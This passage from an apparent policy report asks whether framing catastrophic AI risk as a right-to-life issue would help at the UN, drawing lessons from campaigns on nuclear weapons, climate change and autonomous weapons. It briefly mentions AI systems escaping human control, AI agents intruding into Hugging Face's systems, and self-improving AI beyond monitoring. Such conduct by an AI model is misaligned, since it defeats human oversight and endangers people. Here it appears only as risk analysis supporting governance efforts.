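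Talk of extinction can still alarm people who have spent years opposing pressure on women to have children. A campaigner who mourns the billions of people who will never be born is treating the absence of births as a loss, and these listeners may reasonably ask whether that argument supports such pressure. The safest course is to say that AI must not kill people who are alive, and that people born later should inherit a society they can still govern. The campaigner could also ask for an explicit exclusion like the one in the Maastricht Principles, though that would start an argument with the governments that oppose it.

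Some of those governments and churches might otherwise be allies. The Vatican opposes abortion, and its January 2025 document on AI, *Antiqua et Nova*, warns that autonomous weapons could threaten humanity's survival. No reproductive rights group is publicly known to have refused to support a statement on AI because of its wording, so this loss is a prediction based on other UN disputes.

### Likely gains and losses

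The table compares the translated claim with one that stays in the language of risk and security.

| Audience | Likely gain | Likely loss | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large rights organisations | Shared demands on company power, due diligence and bans | Distrust if the warning comes from the industry, or if it seems to compete with present harms for money | Moderate on their priorities; weak on whether they would join |
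| The public in the United States and Britain | More concern when the message describes harm close to home | Little sign that extinction talk makes people worry less about present harms | Fairly strong on distraction; weak on rights language, which neither study set out to test |
| Developing countries | Votes, in return for training, incident warnings and access to technology | A text mostly about development, with little on loss of control | Moderate on what they want; weak on how they would vote |
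| The Trump administration | Almost none | Small, since it already rejects the Council and UN governance of AI | Strong on its hostility to the UN; moderate on its acceptance of risk language in talks with China |
| China | Some, if the text stresses development and the UN's role | Resistance if the text accuses China or seems to protect the American lead | Moderate, mostly from official statements |
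| Reproductive rights groups | Support for a text that cites the 2018 general comment or excludes claims for the unborn | Opposition to a text that leaves the question open | Weak; no known case involving AI |
| Governments and churches that oppose abortion | Sympathy for the phrase "right to life" | Objections to the 2018 general comment or to an explicit exclusion | Weak; no known case involving AI |

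## What earlier campaigns achieved by changing the language

No UN body has yet voted on a text about catastrophic AI risk and the right to life, so the best evidence of how such a text would fare comes from three older campaigns. Diplomats, lawyers and activists recast nuclear weapons, climate change and autonomous weapons as threats to human rights or to humanity as a whole. They won large majorities at the UN, but most of the states that create these dangers changed their behavior little.

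### Nuclear weapons

An early attempt was the UN Human Rights Committee's *General comment No. 14* (1984), seven short paragraphs on nuclear weapons and the right to life. The Committee wanted states to prohibit the production, testing, possession, deployment and use of these weapons and to recognise these acts as crimes against humanity. It also warned that "human or mechanical error or failure" could cause a nuclear weapon to be used, a concern similar to that of losing control of AI.

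*The Human Rights Committee, the Right to Life and Nuclear Weapons* (Clark, 2018) reports that the French and Austrian members nearly broke the Committee's consensus. A lawyer for Solomon Islands later cited the Committee's comment when the International Court of Justice (ICJ) was considering whether nuclear weapons were legal, but the Court ignored it in its 1996 opinion. The judges accepted that the right to life continues in wartime but said that the law of armed conflict decides which killings are arbitrary, so the right added little to the rules armies already had.

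The number of nuclear warheads fell from about 70,000 in 1986 to 12,241 in January 2025. The 2025 figure is from a Swedish research institute, cited in Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026). But the number fell mainly because of the end of the Cold War and treaties between Washington and Moscow, whose negotiators used the language of security.

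A second campaign began in 2010 and focused on what a nuclear explosion does to people. That year the members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the main agreement against the spread of nuclear weapons, expressed deep concern at the "catastrophic humanitarian consequences" of any use of these weapons. The five nuclear powers that the treaty recognises agreed to this wording. In *Tracing Notions about Catastrophic Humanitarian Consequences*, Caughley credits the wording with giving nuclear disarmament new impetus.

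Norway then invited governments to Oslo in March 2013 to discuss the effects of a nuclear explosion. More than 120 states attended, but the five powers boycotted the meeting, according to The Simons Foundation, a Canadian disarmament group. Mexico and Austria held further conferences in 2014. Reaching Critical Will's *Humanitarian impact of nuclear weapons* reports that the Mexican chair called his conference "the point of no return" and asked for treaty talks with a deadline.

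The organisers had chosen a subject on which doctors and relief workers knew more than generals. Relief agencies could explain that they would be unable to look after the survivors, and people could understand this without knowing any theory of deterrence. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) argues that such research gives diplomats a "fact-based entry point" to a politicised subject.

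On 7 July 2017, 122 states voted for the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. The Netherlands voted against it and Singapore abstained, according to the United Nations' *Conference to Negotiate Legally Binding Instrument Banning Nuclear Weapons Adopts Treaty*. The Dutch delegate said that the treaty conflicted with her country's commitments to NATO and that nobody could verify compliance. The treaty's preamble mentions human survival, human rights law and the health of future generations, which covers all the kinds of language that AI campaigners are now considering.

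No nuclear-armed state took part. *Nuclear Weapons Ban Treaty Adopted* (Sanders-Zakre, 2017) reports that the United States, Britain and France said in a joint statement that the treaty would not eliminate "a single nuclear weapon".

They have been right so far. None of the treaty's parties has nuclear weapons. There were 75 parties when the first review conference opened on 30 November 2026, according to UA.News' *First nuclear weapons ban treaty review conference opens at UN* (2026). The last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals expired in February 2026. In April the number of warheads was rising for the first time in decades, according to RTTNews' *Number Of Nuclear Warheads On The Rise, UN Chief Warns* (2026).

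Supporters of the treaty wanted to make nuclear weapons disreputable and did not expect quick disarmament. The Malaysian delegate said the treaty stigmatised the weapons rather than the states that own them. William Perry, a former US defence secretary, hoped it would help in "delegitimizing nuclear war as an acceptable risk". Stigma may take decades to affect a government's decisions, so it is too early to say that this strategy has failed. But people who expect dangerous AI systems within ten years need a strategy that works faster.

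### Climate change

Climate campaigners relied more directly on human rights. The Inuit petition of 2005 failed as a legal claim, but the Inter-American Commission invited the petition's lead author, Sheila Watt-Cloutier, to a hearing in 2007. That November, small island states met in the Maldives and said in the Malé Declaration that climate change had clear and immediate implications for human rights. They asked the UN's human rights officials to study the subject, and the Human Rights Council commissioned a study in March 2008, in its first resolution on climate change.

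The High Commissioner's office published the study in January 2009. It described how global warming would affect the right to life and several other rights, but expressed doubt that lawyers could treat these effects as violations. Many countries had contributed to the problem, and it was hard to trace a particular injury to a particular government. Much of the harm was also still a projection, as much of the harm from AI is today.

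In July 2022 the General Assembly recognised a human right to a clean, healthy and sustainable environment, by 161 votes to none. Eight countries abstained, including China and Russia. The United States voted in favour but said the resolution created no legal obligations.

By then law students from several Pacific islands had persuaded Vanuatu to seek an opinion from the ICJ, as Internazionale's *Obbligati ad agire* (2026) recounts. The Assembly put the question to the Court in March 2023 without a vote. States and organisations sent 91 written submissions, according to Withers' *ICJ issues landmark opinion on climate change*. The judges also arranged a private meeting with nine scientists from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which Carbon Brief's *ICJ* calls unusual. The climate panel had been publishing assessments for more than thirty years, while the Scientific Panel on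 AI issued its preliminary report only in July 2026. Judges who met the AI experts now would hear much more disagreement.

The Court gave its opinion on 23 July 2025. It called a healthy environment "a precondition" for many human rights, including the rights to life and health, according to *The ICJ acts on climate change*. It concluded that the right to such an environment is essential for enjoying other human rights. The University of Eastern Finland's *Climate Justice at the ICJ*, written by legal researchers, says this was not "a mere rhetorical exercise". The Court did not find that any particular country had violated anyone's rights, because the Assembly had not asked it to.

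The Court was more restrained about future generations. *ICJ Advisory Opinion* explains that the Court included fairness between generations, along with the precautionary approach, among the guiding principles that are part of the applicable law. States must therefore consider the interests of future people when deciding how to carry out their existing duties, but future people do not gain a claim of their own. This is more useful to AI campaigners than the non-binding Declaration on Future Generations, but they would still need to find an existing duty to which the principle could apply.

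The Court's statements about private companies may be more useful. A state can be responsible for breaking its duties if it does not make a reasonable effort to regulate businesses that emit greenhouse gases, and it may have to end the violation and pay compensation. Druzin and colleagues make a similar argument about AI developers, but the Court could rely on decades of climate treaties, and no comparable treaty covers loss of control over AI.

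Campaigners have since had more success with the opinion in courtrooms than in negotiations. Judges have cited it, including in a ruling that the Dutch government was doing too little to protect the people of Bonaire, a Caribbean island. But at the UN climate talks in Belém in November 2025, Saudi Arabia refused to let the final texts mention it, calling any mention a "red, red line", according to The Indian Express' *US, Russia vote against climate resolution on greenhouse emissions at UN*.

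Vanuatu went back to the General Assembly, which endorsed the opinion on 20 May 2026 by 141 votes to 8, with 28 abstentions. Belarus, Iran, Israel, Liberia, Russia, Saudi Arabia, the United States and Yemen voted against the resolution (allAfrica, 2026). The United States had urged other countries to press Vanuatu to withdraw it. Tammy Bruce, the deputy US ambassador, complained of "inappropriate political demands" about fossil fuels (The Nation Thailand, *Historic UN vote backs World Court climate ruling*). Four years earlier, under another president, the United States had voted for the right to a healthy environment.

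Worldwide carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels rose from about 30 billion tonnes in 2005 to about 38 billion in 2025. American emissions fell during those years, but far more because cheap gas replaced coal than because of anything the UN did.

The Netherlands is a better example of rights language changing a government's policy. The Urgenda Foundation, an environmental group, sued the Dutch government for failing to cut emissions quickly enough. In 2019 the Supreme Court relied on the rights to life and to private and family life when it upheld an order to cut emissions to at least 25 per cent below their 1990 level by the end of 2020. The government closed a coal-fired power station in Amsterdam early and narrowly met the target, partly because the pandemic reduced emissions. Urgenda had an independent court that could order the government to act, and a government that was prepared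 to obey. A campaigner on AI risk would need both in the United States, and would be unlikely to find either in China.

### Autonomous weapons

The campaign on autonomous weapons is the closest to AI in subject matter, and it began at the Human Rights Council. Christof Heyns, the UN's independent expert on unlawful killings, reported to the Council in 2013 on robots that could select and attack targets without further human intervention. He asked every state to suspend the testing, production and use of these robots until governments had agreed on rules. Ali and Ramamurthy (2025) quote two of his reasons in *Humanity at the Crossroads*: nobody could be held properly accountable for what the machines did, and a robot should not have the power to decide who lives and who dies.

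Governments soon took the subject to a different forum. In November 2013 the members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts especially cruel or indiscriminate weapons, agreed to hold expert talks, which began in May 2014. The move brought in the diplomats and officers who negotiate about weapons, but the convention's members decide by consensus, so any one member can block an agreement.

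Moving the talks also narrowed the subject. The convention deals with war, and its delegates have mostly discussed whether machines can distinguish soldiers from civilians and how much control a commander must keep. Ali and Ramamurthy point out that police could use such weapons too. Human rights law would allow police to use lethal force only as a last resort to protect life, and a protocol about armed conflict might not cover police operations.

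On 4 September 2026, after years of talks, the convention's expert group settled on the elements of a possible agreement, according to Prompt Media's *ONU discută reglementarea armelor autonome bazate pe inteligență artificială* (2026). Rights organisations then asked for a one-year mandate to negotiate a binding protocol. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) combines the language of human rights with that of catastrophic risk, much as Türk does, warning of unlawful killings and biased algorithms as well as "existential dangers".

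They did not get that mandate. Early on 21 November the convention's 128 parties agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but not to make it binding, as CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports. Nearly 100 countries had wanted binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN disarmament chief, said that a binding agreement was "still open", in Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). The expert group may still recommend one.

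The military powers have shifted their position slightly by accepting the expert group's report and the two-year mandate, but they have not stopped developing the weapons. Ambassador Frederico Meyer of Brazil, one of the seven countries that had proposed negotiations, complained that technology was moving faster than diplomacy.

Supporters could negotiate a treaty outside the convention, without the countries that object. A month before the Geneva meeting, 163 states in a General Assembly committee backed negotiations. Campaigners against landmines took this route in the 1990s after the same convention produced only weak restrictions, and the nuclear ban also came from a conference that could decide by vote. A treaty on autonomous weapons negotiated this way might be stronger, but Russia and the United States would probably refuse to join.

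The convention has succeeded before with a weapon that had hardly any victims. In 1995 its members banned lasers designed to blind people permanently, before any army had used them widely. The United States supported the ban even though it had been developing such lasers. Blindness is easy to imagine, and the Red Cross and others had argued that inflicting it deliberately was cruel. But the lasers were not very important to any army, and governments would find it harder to give up drones that choose their own targets, or the most capable AI models, on which they expect both their armies and their economies to depend.

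### Experiments on wording

These histories cannot isolate the effect of the wording. Vanuatu, for example, had capable diplomats and a coastline being lost to rising seas as well as a human rights argument. Experiments can change the wording and hold everything else constant, but they usually measure public opinion rather than what governments do.

In *Human Rights Organizations as Agents of Change* (2015), Kyla Jo McEntire, Michele Leiby and Matthew Krain randomly assigned people to different versions of a human rights campaign against sleep deprivation as a form of torture. Some versions gave facts, some told one person's story, and others urged people to act. The personal story was the most consistently effective, largely because it provoked emotion. The experiment compared ways of presenting an accepted human rights issue, so it did not test the effect of presenting a risk as a rights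 issue.

The evidence that personal stories increase donations is also weaker than fundraisers tend to assume. In a well-known 2007 experiment by Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Paul Slovic, people who had just earned five dollars gave an average of $2.38 after reading about a hungry girl named Rokia, and $1.14 after reading statistics about hunger. A replication published in 2023, with about 1,000 participants, found no such difference. AI campaigners should therefore not rely heavily on finding a victim whose story will move people.

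The best test of future-generations language comes from climate research. *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu et al., 2024) tested eleven short interventions on 59,440 people in 63 countries. In one, participants wrote a letter to a child they knew, who would read it as an adult in 25 years, about what they were doing to keep the planet habitable. This increased support for climate policies by 2.6 per cent compared with a control group, the largest increase from any of the eleven. None of the interventions got people to put more effort into a task that paid for planting trees, and several reduced their effort.

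An effect of that size could matter in a close referendum but would rarely change a government's position. The wording of the exercise had participants thinking about a particular child who was already alive, so campaigns about today's ten-year-olds are closer to what the researchers tested than campaigns about people born in 2200.

In *Simple reframing unlikely to boost public support for climate policy* (2016), Thomas Bernauer and Liam McGrath found even less reason to expect much from new wording. They gave Americans reasons for climate policy that had little to do with climate, such as better health and economic benefits. These arguments did not increase support more than the usual ones about avoiding climate damage. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments with AI headlines measured what people worry about, not whether they support a policy.

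None of these experiments tested diplomats, and none described the same AI danger to one group as a risk, to another as a matter of the right to life, and to a third as a matter of future generations. Joshua Kertzer's *Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior* (2022) partly addresses the first gap. It compared 162 pairs of results from experiments on political elites and on the public, and found that the two groups responded more alike than political scientists usually suppose. But ambassadors vote on instructions from their governments, so an experiment could show that they found a right-to-life argument moving without showing that their governments would change their votes.

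### How far the comparison with AI holds

| Danger | Known victims when the campaign began | States that mainly create it | Time to the main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Survivors of Hiroshima, Nagasaki and nuclear tests | Nine nuclear-armed states | 7 years from the 2010 wording to the ban treaty |
| Climate change | Arctic and island communities | Almost all, with China and the United States emitting most | 20 years from the Inuit petition to the ICJ opinion |
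| Autonomous weapons | Few or none in 2013 | The United States, Russia, China, Israel and several others | 13 years so far, with no treaty |
| Loss of control over AI | No known deaths | Chiefly the United States and China | Unknown |

Victims gave the nuclear and climate campaigns much of their authority. Setsuko Thurlow, who survived the bombing of Hiroshima as a girl, moved many delegates to tears when she spoke after the 2017 vote. Vanuatu's ambassador could tell the General Assembly that "the harm is real" because the sea was already damaging his country. Nobody can give comparable testimony about an AI system that escaped control and killed people. Someone wrongly refused benefits by an algorithm can describe a real injustice, but her experience is little evidence of whether a more capable system would obey its developers.

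A serious accident would supply the testimony and would probably persuade more governments than any change of wording, but it might come too late. In the meantime, campaigners can make some use of near misses. Hugging Face's engineers can describe what it was like to have OpenAI's agents inside their systems, though a break-in at a software company will not move an audience as much as Thurlow did.

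A limit on frontier AI would need the agreement of only two host governments to cover most of the industry, whereas climate negotiators need cooperation from almost every country. But history gives little reason to think that having so few parties is enough to secure agreement. In 1946, when only the United States had nuclear weapons, it proposed placing atomic energy under international control. The Soviet Union did not trust the plan and tested its own bomb in 1949.

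Other countries have more influence over AI than they had over nuclear weapons. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines needed to produce the most advanced chips, and factories in Taiwan make most of those chips. The European Union can set conditions for selling AI to its 450 million people. If these places joined a treaty, it could seriously hurt an American developer's business even if the United States stayed out. They would have to defy an ally, though, and the Netherlands cited its alliance when it voted against the nuclear ban.

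An AI campaign would also have to choose between forums. A consensus forum would include the United States and China, but either could block anything it disliked, as Russia and the United States have done with autonomous weapons. In the General Assembly, a majority could adopt stronger language on the right to life or future generations without their support. A campaign could use both forums if the Assembly set out what most countries expected and the host states negotiated limits separately, but the Assembly's resolutions on autonomous weapons have not yet led to limits in the Geneva talks.

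The greatest difference between these campaigns and one on AI may be the time available. Even the nuclear ban, the quickest of the main results, took seven years to get from an opening statement to a treaty, and another three and a half to enter into force. If Hubinger is right that the next decade could be fatal, an AI campaign that moved at the same speed might finish after the most important decisions had been made.

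Nobel laureates and others who met at the Vatican in July 2026 argue in the Global Nobel Laureates Assembly's *Humanity at the Threshold* (2026) that the world missed its chance to avoid a permanent nuclear danger but still has time to restrain AI "while the choice remains ours". The document mentions human rights and future generations, but its demands are technical. It calls for no organisation to let AI improve itself without human involvement unless people can monitor and stop the process, and for governments to enable a coordinated slowdown with outside evaluations. Nuclear campaigners began after states had built their arsenals and planned their defence around them, while AI campaigners are asking governments to act before they depend on systems that nobody can safely switch off.
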